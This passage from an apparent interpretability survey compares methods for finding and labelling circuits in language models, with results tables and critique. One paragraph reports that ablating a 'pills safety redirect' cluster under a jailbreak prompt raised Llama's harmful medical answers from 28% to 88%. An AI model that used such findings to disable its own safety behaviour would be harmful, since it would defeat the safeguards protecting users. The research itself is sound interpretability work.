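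The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included, as edges are added from the highest score to the lowest. The area is the probability that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

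GCL's median AUROC on the held-out cases was 0.946. The median was 0.926 without message passing, when the network scored each edge from that edge's records alone. This difference of 0.020 is not much larger than the variation between training runs, about 0.014 for each version. EAP-IG, run from scratch on each case, had the highest median. Plain EAP scored only slightly lower than GCL, so the past circuits added little to what attribution already provides.

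A predicted circuit can also be poor even when its AUROC is high. The median circuit in the test contains 5.7% of its model's edges, which would be 57 edges in a model with 1,000. If 47 wrong edges ranked above all 57 right ones, and every other wrong edge ranked below them, the AUROC would still be 0.95, but only 10 of the top 57 edges would be right.

Tan and colleagues therefore also tested circuits that were no larger than the correct circuit. In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method selected. The AUROC column uses every score as a possible cut-off, whereas the figures above use ten fixed circuit sizes. Cross-validation chose a different version of GCL for the AUROC column. ACDC is an older from-scratch method that tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect.

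| Method | Learns from past circuits | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | Yes | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | Yes | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| EAP | No | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | No | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| ACDC | No | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |

All three from-scratch methods did better than GCL on every measure in the table. The table also gives stronger evidence that message passing helps, since removing it lowered precision and recall by about 0.15 each.

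GCL needs about as many runs of the model on a new task as EAP does, plus a run of its own network. It scores each edge but doesn't assign roles. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models. Transfer to ordinary models is uncertain because the benchmark models lack the normalisation layers of a typical transformer, and because GCL learns from known circuits, which ordinary models don't have.

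### A policy that removes edges

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning on GPT-2 small to train a program without known circuits, rewarding it for finding circuits that work. The program is a policy, a network that chooses one action after another.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first scores all 32,000 or so edges and keeps the top 3,000. The policy then removes edges from this set. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After every cut, Khadka's program runs the model with the missing edges carrying signals from a corrupted prompt, and measures faithfulness as

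f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the mismatch between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and KL_cut is the mismatch with every edge cut. The reward for a step is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the target, set to the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together. Cutting 300 edges earns 0.1, but letting faithfulness fall 0.02 below the target costs the same amount.

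Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, though these are four wordings each of three tasks: IOI, "greater than" and completing the documentation of a Python function. To test the policy, Khadka froze its weights, ran it several times on each of seven other behaviours and kept the most faithful circuit for each. In a second test, Khadka gave the policy a short period of extra training, known as a warm start, on the new behaviour.

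The table gives the number of edges in each circuit. For ACDC and EAP-IG, the circuit is the smallest one tested that had a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

| Held-out behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Frozen policy | Policy after warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 628 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 480 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 491 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached | 1,175 | 290 |
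| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 779 | 700 |
| Country capitals | Not reached | 3,000 | 753 | 650 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 819 | 700 |

The frozen policy's circuit for gendered pronouns had a faithfulness of 0.997. Faithfulness was between 0.83 and 0.87 on the two syllogism behaviours, capitals, and multiple choice. The warm start raised faithfulness to at least 0.92 on all the behaviours except capitals, where it reached 0.89. Where ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.9, its circuits were much smaller. EAP-IG did well on some behaviours but needed most of the 3,000 edges on others.

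The frozen policy still does some searching on each new behaviour, although Khadka describes it as working without any. Each use takes about 2,500 runs of the model and relies on measured faithfulness to guide every cut and choose which circuit to keep. The warm start adds roughly 40,000 runs, whereas ACDC needed between 3,400 and 9,800 for these behaviours.

The best evidence that past training helps is a comparison with policies trained from scratch. Khadka trained a new policy from random weights on each of the seven held-out behaviours, for 200 rounds instead of the warm start's 80. On six of the seven, the new policies found circuits that were 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than the warm-started policy's and at best about as faithful. The previously trained policy also did more than follow the attribution ranking. On nine of ten behaviours (the seven held-out ones and the three training tasks),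 its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size built from the top-ranked edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out if edges were chosen by attribution score alone.

The policy reuses a method of pruning. Its input describes each edge by its attribution score and rank, the layers and types of the components it joins, and whether it feeds a head's queries, keys or values. The input doesn't include the head's number, so the policy can tell mover head 9.9 from other heads in layer 9 only by the scores and connections on the current task, and it could not have learned that 9.9 copies names. Khadka likewise concludes that the policy transfers a general pruning skill rather than particular circuits.

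The frozen policy's circuits contain most of the components that earlier researchers had named, including all seven for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance, because a circuit of several hundred edges could touch a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks. Khadka also found that random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero, which is better evidence that the particular edges matter. Khadka writes that the method automates "the search alone, not the interpretation".

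Relying on EAP-IG also limits which behaviours the policy can handle, because the policy can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has discarded. Khadka had to leave out induction, one of the best-studied mechanisms in language models, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a starting set of about 16,000 edges.

### From a small model's circuit to a larger one's

A predictor can use knowledge of particular components if it is tied to particular models. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a matrix, W, with a row for each head and MLP block in a small model and a column for each one in a larger model. For a new task, a researcher runs attribution on the small model to get a list of scores, s. The product sW gives a predicted score for every component of the larger model.

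To train W, Shao and colleagues converted the predicted scores into dials like those in the string-editing study, except that setting a dial to 0 replaces a component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt instead of with an average. They adjusted W to keep the dials as low as possible while the larger model's predictions stayed close to normal. This training doesn't require knowing any of the larger model's circuits. They trained W on five tasks and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each task served as the test once.

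Circuits predicted for a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from a 1-billion-parameter one scored 0.44 on average, measured as the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Attribution run directly on the larger model scored 0.38, and an untrained W scored 0.25. Shuffling the small model's scores among its components made the predictions worse on all six tasks, so the small model's circuit carries useful information.

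The win over direct attribution is less impressive because attribution barely beat the untrained W on IOI and addition and only equalled it on subtraction. When the larger model had 8 billion parameters, direct attribution scored 0.73 and the prediction scored 0.46. Between Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, direct attribution scored 0.82 and the prediction scored 0.29.

Of these methods, this one is the closest to using a catalogue. If the small model's scores for a task were already stored, W could predict a circuit in the larger model without further experiments. But both the stored scores and the prediction would indicate only how much each component matters. W must also be retrained for every new pair of models.

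### Two roles built into the search

In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) train a new mask for every task and learn nothing from past circuits, but their method assigns roles as it searches. They compared the published circuits for IOI and acronyms (completing "The Three Letter Acronym (TL" with "A") and sorted the heads into two general roles: functional nodes, which transform information, and passthrough nodes, which pass it on with little change.

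Each attention head or MLP neuron gets three trainable numbers, for the probabilities that it is unimportant, passthrough or functional. Training alternates between two stages. One looks for a small set of nodes that keeps the model's predictions and right answers intact. The other assigns roles to those nodes by measuring how much each one changes the similarities between tokens:

FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

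X contains the vectors that enter the node, one per token, and Y contains the vectors that leave it. Sim lists the similarity of each pair of tokens, and the bars denote overall size. If tokens that were alike before the node are still alike after it, FI is low and the node counts as passthrough. The training formula favours the functional role when FI is above 1.

This number probably does not separate moving information from transforming it. A perfect previous-token head only moves information, but it gives each position its neighbour's content, so it can change which positions resemble each other. A single MLP neuron outputs one number per token, and the similarity calculation keeps only its sign. How known heads are sorted is also debatable. Zheng and colleagues count mover heads as functional, although these heads copy a name in IOI.

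The method finds nodes that affect accuracy. On the acronym task in GPT-2, removing the 60 or so nodes it selected cut accuracy by 97.5%, while removing the same number of random nodes had no effect. Activation patching, the best of the other methods, selected about 35 nodes, and removing them cut accuracy by 54.7%. These tests don't show whether the nodes are specific to acronyms.

Zheng and colleagues credit the roles for much of this success, because a version that assigned roles only after finishing the search cut accuracy by just 4.3%. Their listed settings leave some doubt about this. For acronyms in GPT-2, they list 60 rounds of training and 60 of warm-up, which doesn't use roles. If the warm-up counts towards the total, roles had no effect on that result. The warm-up figure may be a misprint, since they list only 5 or 10 rounds for the other settings.

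The method recovered four of the eight heads in the published acronym circuit. Two of its labels matched the expected roles, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. The other two heads had each played both roles in earlier experiments, so either label is defensible.

These two roles can help sort a catalogue's entries, but they are too coarse to serve as the catalogue itself. For the task with three cities, we could use them to predict only that some components move information and others transform it, which is true of almost any circuit. The roles also can't be stored as lasting facts about a head, because the method computes them from activity on one task. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the same node may get a different label on another task.

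## Can stored feature labels explain a new attribution graph?

Stored labels can help people read a new attribution graph, and they work best when the graph concerns named things, such as cities and states. On addition, they have revealed almost nothing about the known mechanism. In both cases, someone has to trace the graph before the labels are useful.

If a database already labels a feature "Texas", a researcher who finds it in a new graph may not have to study it again.

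### From a prompt to a graph

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should continue with "Austin". *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced a way to map which features led to such an answer. The method builds a replacement model by swapping the MLP blocks for transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate what those blocks compute using only a few active features at a time.

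*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to trace the graph for one prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and swap in the transcoders. Add an error term for whatever they fail to reproduce on this prompt.
2. Freeze the attention patterns. The graph can then show what the heads carried between tokens, but not why they attended where they did.
3. Take one node at a time and run a backward pass from it, which gives the weight of every edge into that node.
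4. Remove weak nodes and edges. The paper keeps the top nodes that together supply 80% of the total influence, and the top edges that supply 98%.

The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

w = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

where a is a feature's activity. The weight depends on how active s is on this prompt and on the frozen attention patterns, and both change when the prompt changes. Researchers therefore trace a new graph every time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), for example, traces separate graphs for selected tokens in a model's written reasoning.

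### Labels and supernodes

A feature label is a short description, usually written by a language model. The main evidence is top-activating text, meaning the passages on which the feature is most active. The label writer may also see which tokens' logits the feature raises or lowers most. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores this evidence for many features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give examples from the Dallas graph, shortened here:

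| Label | Where the feature is most active |
|---|---|
| Texas (state) | Mentions of Texas and of places in Texas |
| Dallas (city) | Mentions of Dallas and of local names such as the "Dallas Morning News" |
| Say capital city | Words such as "in" and "the" just before a place name |
| Capital (economics) | The word "capital" in text about loans and production |

The "say capital city" feature prepares the model to write the name of a capital, so it belongs near the output. The last feature's label is accurate but can still mislead. The feature is active because the prompt contains the word "capital", but the question is not about money.

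A graph can contain hundreds of features, so researchers combine those with similar roles into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, the main supernodes show that the model first identifies the state, Texas, and then its capital.

Reading a graph therefore involves tracing it, labelling its features and grouping them, and a catalogue helps with some of these steps more than others. Tracing has to be repeated for every prompt. Each feature could in principle be labelled only once, because the same feature can appear in many graphs. Grouping usually has to be redone, because the useful groups depend on the question. For the Dallas prompt, one supernode can hold all the neighbouring states, but Texas needs its own supernode. The software library *circuit-tracer* computes the graph and lets the user annotate it in a browser.

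### Grouping by a language model

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest possible way to automate the labelling and grouping. They traced graphs in Gemma 2 2B and gave GPT-5 mini five top-activating texts for each feature and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini wrote a label for each feature, then grouped the labels in three passes. It first named supernodes for the 50 most influential features. It then assigned the rest, in batches of 50, to existing supernodes, occasionally to new ones, or to none. Finally, it merged duplicate supernodes and dropped irrelevant ones. It had no access to the graph's edges, or to the layer and token at which each feature was active.

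This procedure reuses stored texts, but GPT-5 mini wrote a new label for every feature. It had access to the current prompt when it did so, though it was instructed to use the prompt only to settle ambiguities. A catalogue of finished labels might do somewhat worse.

The researchers compared the supernodes with ones people had made for 15 graphs. A language model condensed the labels of each supernode's members into one description. A model then used the description in two tests. In the feature test, it had to pick the one label out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In the text test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

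| Who made the groups | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The feature test probably favors GPT-5 mini, because it formed its groups by comparing labels of this kind. People may have grouped features using information that the labels don't include, such as a feature's place in the graph. The text test is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5 mini and people do about equally well on it.

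Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of the 100 graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Of the other three graphs, two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none.

GPT-5 mini presumably learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have named a group "Texas" on weak evidence, but the researchers instructed it to take names only from the labels. They also tested the groups by steering, which means changing the activity of features and observing the output. Setting the intermediate group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling it raised the probability, both on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The features therefore affect the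 answer, although steering an equally large group with a different label would have been a useful comparison.

The method also works on graphs of MLP neurons, but less well. GPT-5 mini grouped only 21.6% of the neurons in the capitals graphs, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. Part of the gap arises because Patel and colleagues deliberately kept about three times as many neurons as features per graph. But the neuron graphs also sometimes lacked the important step. For a question about Burlington, the neuron graph lacked the Vermont supernode found in the transcoder graph.

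Using the labels to read graphs whose mechanism nobody knows is more demanding. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and looked through the ten rated highest. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many supernodes concerned rivers, though the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but they did not test this by steering, so the explanation drawn from the labels is still a hypothesis.

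### Labels that miss the mechanism

The method worked much less well on addition. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers through two parallel routes, one for exact single-digit sums and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues tested it on about 200 sums, such as 114 + 405, to see whether the supernodes would show these routes.

A language model sorted the names of all 1,885 supernodes. Only 12, under 1%, named a step in arithmetic, while 65% named input tokens and 29% were about outputting a number. Typical names were "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency".

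Yet the supernodes in 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether the members of a group belong together, not whether the group reveals anything about the computation. The scores on the 15 human-annotated graphs have the same limitation.

A likely cause is that the labels are based on top-activating text. Many numbers in ordinary writing are years and prices, so a feature that helps with sums may be most active on a year or a price. The label "year digits" would then fit those texts but poorly describe what the feature does in 114 + 405. The instructions may have made matters worse by requiring GPT-5 mini to discard groups that describe token shape or sentence structure. This makes sense for questions about capitals but could remove patterns that matter in arithmetic. Patel and colleagues think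 that better descriptions and grouping could still recover the two routes.

The problem extends beyond numbers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites evidence that feature descriptions often fail to specify what activates the feature. It proposes adding information from the feature's weights and from the attention heads that feed it. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the information from them could be stored in a catalogue.

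### Describing features by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, object to top-activating text on more general grounds. It shows where a feature is active, but the cause may lie much earlier in the text and the effect may come much later. They call this locality bias and measured it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took the texts that most activated each of 128 random neurons per layer and calculated which earlier tokens were responsible. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of the activity only in the first three layers.

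They describe each feature instead by an attribution profile, which consists of two lists for every prompt:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to logit j = a · ∂zⱼ/∂a

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i, a is the feature's activity and zⱼ is the logit of a possible next token. On the Dallas prompt, we expect a Texas neuron to have a high input attribution for "Dallas" and a high output contribution to "Austin".

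Arora and colleagues form supernodes by comparing the profiles of every pair of neurons. On each prompt they calculate p, the similarity of the two input lists, and q, the similarity of the two output lists, and set negative values to zero. They combine these as 2pq/(p + q) and average the result over the prompts on which both neurons appear. A prompt's score is zero if either similarity is zero or negative, so two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin" don't count as alike. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the neuron pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

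One language model then writes a description of each cluster, and another uses the description to predict the numbers in the cluster's profile. The score is the correlation between predicted and real numbers. Arora and colleagues tried this on eight supernodes that people had already made for the Dallas question:

| Description of | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the supernode | 0.774 | 0.779 |
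| What it does to the output | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts. They also scored the descriptions on the same prompts the model had used to write them, so the correlations don't measure how well a description would fit a new prompt.

On a set of questions about capitals, the whole procedure divided the neurons into 64 clusters. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Most ablations hardly changed this, but a few had the effects that the clusters' labels suggest. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

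Arora and colleagues also used the method on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, where they had no earlier circuit to copy. Ablating a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, so the label described a real function of the cluster. Another cluster is labelled "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another, though they think it is mainly involved in following instructions in general. The capitals clusters also have inconsistent labels. For example, cluster 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the next.

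A catalogue could avoid the unstable names by storing the profiles themselves. But a profile records what a feature did on one set of prompts, so a profile from geography questions may not show what the same neuron does in medical advice. Top-activating text can be used for any prompt, but it may not show what the feature does on that prompt.

### Testing features on related prompts

A third method runs small experiments on each feature. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, starts from a traced graph and has a language model write about five to ten related prompts, or probes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Wilmington, one probe is "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". Birardi records where each feature is active in every probe, then applies fixed rules to give it one of four roles:

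- A dictionary feature is active on the same word every time.
- A concept feature responds to several related words, such as a painter's name and the title of a painting.
- Relationship features are active across much of the sentence.
- A "say X" feature is active mainly on words such as "is" and "the", in layer 7 or later. The rules find X by looking for a nearby content word, usually the one that follows.

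The rules need a list of such linking words in each language. They failed on a French prompt until Birardi added French ones.

One feature in the Dallas graph had the stored label "AssemblyCulture", which would not have helped a reader. The probes led to the label "(Texas) related", and the feature's top-activating text was a Texas government document that mentions Austin. The stored evidence was adequate, but the label described the wrong aspect of it. Probes can separate such aspects because they change the subject while keeping the sentence similar.

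The 2025 version supported the labels only with correlations. A 2026 revision added interventions that try to replace one answer with another. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, for instance, Birardi suppressed features with Texas labels and amplified features with California labels, then checked whether the new answer appeared in the model's output. As a control, Birardi ignored the labels and used the most influential features in each graph, up to the same total influence.

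| Type of question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with the most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 56 | 16.1% | 7.1% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because, for each pair, the labelled column gives the best result from several combinations of labelled groups, while the control had only one set of features. With the same combination (state and capital) at a fixed strength for every pair of states, the success rate is 43.6%, still ten times the control's.

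For the Dallas graph, Birardi also compared the automatic labels with a published human annotation of 22 features. The aim was to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about each of the other 49 states. The automatic labels succeeded for 40 states and the human labels for 38. When the human labels were shuffled among the same 22 features, they succeeded for none, so the original labels did help identify which features to use. The human annotation needed far fewer features per attempt, averaging four compared with 97 for the automatic one.

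A label can also fit the probes but be too imprecise. Birardi tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company that makes Windows to the founder of Oculus, but the model produced "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset. The features labelled "Oculus" apparently encoded the company's product.

### Has anyone predicted a graph?

No published study appears to have predicted which features or links an attribution graph would contain before tracing it. All three annotation methods start from a finished graph and make it quicker to read. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) predicts whether a step of a model's reasoning is correct, but it first traces the step and bases the prediction on the shape of the graph.

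The 100 capitals questions come closest to a test of prediction. The known Dallas circuit implied that each new graph would contain features for the intermediate state or country, and 99 of them did. This was a successful prediction of the features' role, but not of the particular features or links.

Birardi's revision compares finished graphs with each other, which gives some idea of how well a simple forecast would do. One such forecast would be that the graph for Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento, contains the same labelled features as the graph for Dallas. The Dallas graph has 203 labelled features and the Oakland graph has 210, and they share 148. The forecast would therefore have found 70% of the labelled features in the Oakland graph, and 73% of the features it named would have been correct.

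However, Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair. The next table gives averages for each type of question. Birardi describes the overlaps as comparisons between rewordings of a prompt, but the number of comparisons (1,225 for 50 states) matches the number of possible pairs of states.

| Type of question | Overlap between two graphs (IoU) | Shared features with the same label in both | Shared features with unrelated labels |
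|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 0.47 | 77% | 7% |
| Authors of books | 0.31 | 48% | 40% |
| Founders of companies | 0.36 | 65% | 18% |
| First names of painters | 0.29 | 71% | 19% |

The labels of the remaining shared features change with the question. In the Oakland graph, 15 features previously labelled "Say (Austin)" are labelled "Say (Sacramento)".

Copying an old graph works best for the parts that have little effect on the specific answer. For the state capitals, overlap falls from 0.54 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. This fits Li and Subramani's conclusion that the features recurring across IOI prompts encode the sentence template.

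Stored labels might help a forecaster find the features that copying leaves out. The forecaster could keep the features for "capital" and "state", remove those for Dallas and Texas, and look up the ones for Oakland and California. But some labels may be too narrow. The 15 relabelled features probably help to produce capitals in general, so a forecaster who trusted the label "Say (Austin)" would remove features that the Oakland graph needs. The forecaster would also have to predict the links, and Birardi's comparisons cover only the features.

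## Why do predictions from known mechanisms fail?

A catalogue entry describes what a component did in one model, on one set of prompts, with the rest of the model running normally. Predictions can fail when any of these conditions changes, and readers usually can't tell from the entry when this will happen. For example, GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads send no useful signal on the Colored Objects task, and labels based on ordinary text are too coarse to show how a model adds numbers. Researchers have studied four causes of failure more closely: misleading attention patterns, tasks that contain several mechanisms, changes in the prompt, and components that compensate for each other.

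### Attention patterns that mislead

The quickest way to apply a catalogue to a new model is to look for heads with the attention patterns that mattered in an old one. Xu tested this on IOI, "greater than", series such as days and months, and a task about which of two people lives in which city. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion of them for each token.

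For IOI, Xu selected four types of head by attention alone. The movers were the five heads whose attention at the last word most favoured the right name over the wrong one. The inhibition heads were five whose attention strongly favoured the wrong name. Xu then replaced each group's outputs with their averages over the prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. An answer counts as correct only if the right name is the most probable next token.

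| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging removal is different in each model. To explain the gain from removing Pythia's movers, Xu proposes that the earlier layers have already computed the answer by about layer 9 and that the later heads attend to the right name as a result.

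These "movers" passed a weaker test than those in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues also checked that their movers copy the names they attend to and affect the logits directly. The Pythia result is therefore strong evidence against catalogue entries that record only an attention pattern, but weaker evidence against entries that also record what a head writes.

Two figures for OLMoE depend heavily on the choice of measure. Removing its inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads do work against the wrong name, but the right name stays ahead without them. The 26-point accuracy gain from removing the previous-token heads is less surprising than it looks, because OLMoE already ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. Its errors came from other words, such as function words, that outranked both names. Nearly all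 of the gain must come from prompts where the right name was already ahead of the wrong one, so it is weak evidence about how the model chooses between the names.

### How much damage random heads do

For each comparison, Xu drew ten random sets of heads from the same layers as controls. In OLMoE, removing the random sets lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the 18-point loss from removing the movers is well outside the random variation. The 32-point loss from removing OLMo's inhibition heads also looks real, since removing random sets in that model lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

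The evidence for OLMo's movers is weaker. Removing them caused a 17-point drop, but removing random sets caused an average drop of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 8.8, so some random sets probably did as much damage. The 7-point gain in Pythia is also only about one standard deviation above the random average of 2.7.

A single random draw can give a very different impression from several. Xu first used one draw per comparison, and in OLMo that draw raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the inhibition heads look more special than they did against ten draws. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the companion paper on methods, reports a more extreme case from a copying test in Pythia 1B. Removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while removing eight other sets gave an average of 8%.

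Random controls are least useful in the first layer, where almost any damage is harmful. For series such as days and months, all five heads selected in OLMo were in layer 0. Removing them lowered performance by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 on average. The result for "greater than" was much clearer in Pythia, where removing the five heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the first year lowered performance by 69 points, while removing random sets had no effect. Removing the corresponding heads lowered performance by only 1 point in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE.

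The task about cities produced the most misleading selection of heads. In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to look up the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the prompt, and Xu thinks their usual output interferes with the task. After excluding heads of this kind, Xu found another five whose removal lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding these heads failed in OLMo because 78% of its heads mainly attend to the first token, including the ones that matter for this task.

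Xu therefore recommends removing each selected head individually. In OLMo, this showed that three of the five heads helped with the task, one hurt performance and one had no effect. Individual removal is a sensible check on a group of heads predicted from a catalogue, but it can't detect heads that compensate for each other when one is removed.

### Differences between training runs

Each of the three models was trained only once, so their differences could come from the training data, the architecture or chance. Chance alone can move a mechanism to other heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model, with the same design but different random seeds. The model was trained on simple stories, some of which contain a secret code that it must recall later. The paper's method picked out a different group of heads in each run.

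Head numbers from the first run also picked out important heads in the second, but not vice versa. In the first run, removing its own four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing the heads with the second run's numbers had almost no effect. In the second run, removing the heads with the first run's numbers cut accuracy from 53% to 25%, slightly more than removing its own group did.

Different training may also explain why Xu's result for GPT-2 small conflicts with earlier work. Xu reports that the model gives the right name on 13% of IOI prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* measured a logit difference of 3.48, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found.

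Xu probably tested a different model from the one in which the IOI circuit was found. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, with the public nanoGPT code. This model has the same number of layers and heads as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but different weights. The IOI paper doesn't say where its GPT-2 came from, so we can only infer that the models differ. If they do, the 13% is not evidence about the IOI paper's model, and a catalogue needs to identify the exact weights as well as the architecture.

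### One task, several mechanisms

A prediction can also fail within a single model if what we call one task is really several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks. IOI, for example, can involve two or three people and use names or single letters.

The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. They then ran each circuit on the prompts of another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful on those prompts than that variant's own circuit, by more than a margin for noise.

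| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Tracking items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If we count each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. Someone who copied a circuit from one variant to another would therefore have been right 63% of the time, even though both variants had the same task name.

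Circuits transfer less well as the task variants become less alike. In one task, a prompt lists which item is in which box and then asks about one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Its overlap with the circuit for the eighth item was 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions.

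Transfer in only one direction could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. In Llama, a circuit drawn mainly from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit drawn mainly from sums of two did not work for sums of three. A catalogue might therefore do better to store the circuit for the harder variant. Measuring overlap does little to identify one-way transfer, because median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways.

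The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Even these aren't conclusive, because a task can have several working circuits, and two searches may return different ones by chance. The researchers estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for differences between searches.

To address this, they sort the prompts before looking for a circuit. For each prompt, they score every edge by attribution and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. They compress each set into 20 numbers, group prompts with similar numbers, and search for a circuit in each group.

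When the prompts came from two different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one of them. Variants were harder to separate. For the seven pairs with no transfer, 87% to 100% of prompts were in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. The groups' circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in four of these pairs, while circuits from random groups showed some division in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups to the known number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know.

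The method needs attribution scores for the new prompts, so it can't help with predictions made before any experiments. But it could improve the catalogue by showing which prompts each entry covers. An entry for "IOI with two names" would cover fewer prompts than one for "IOI", but would be more reliable.

### Changes in the prompt

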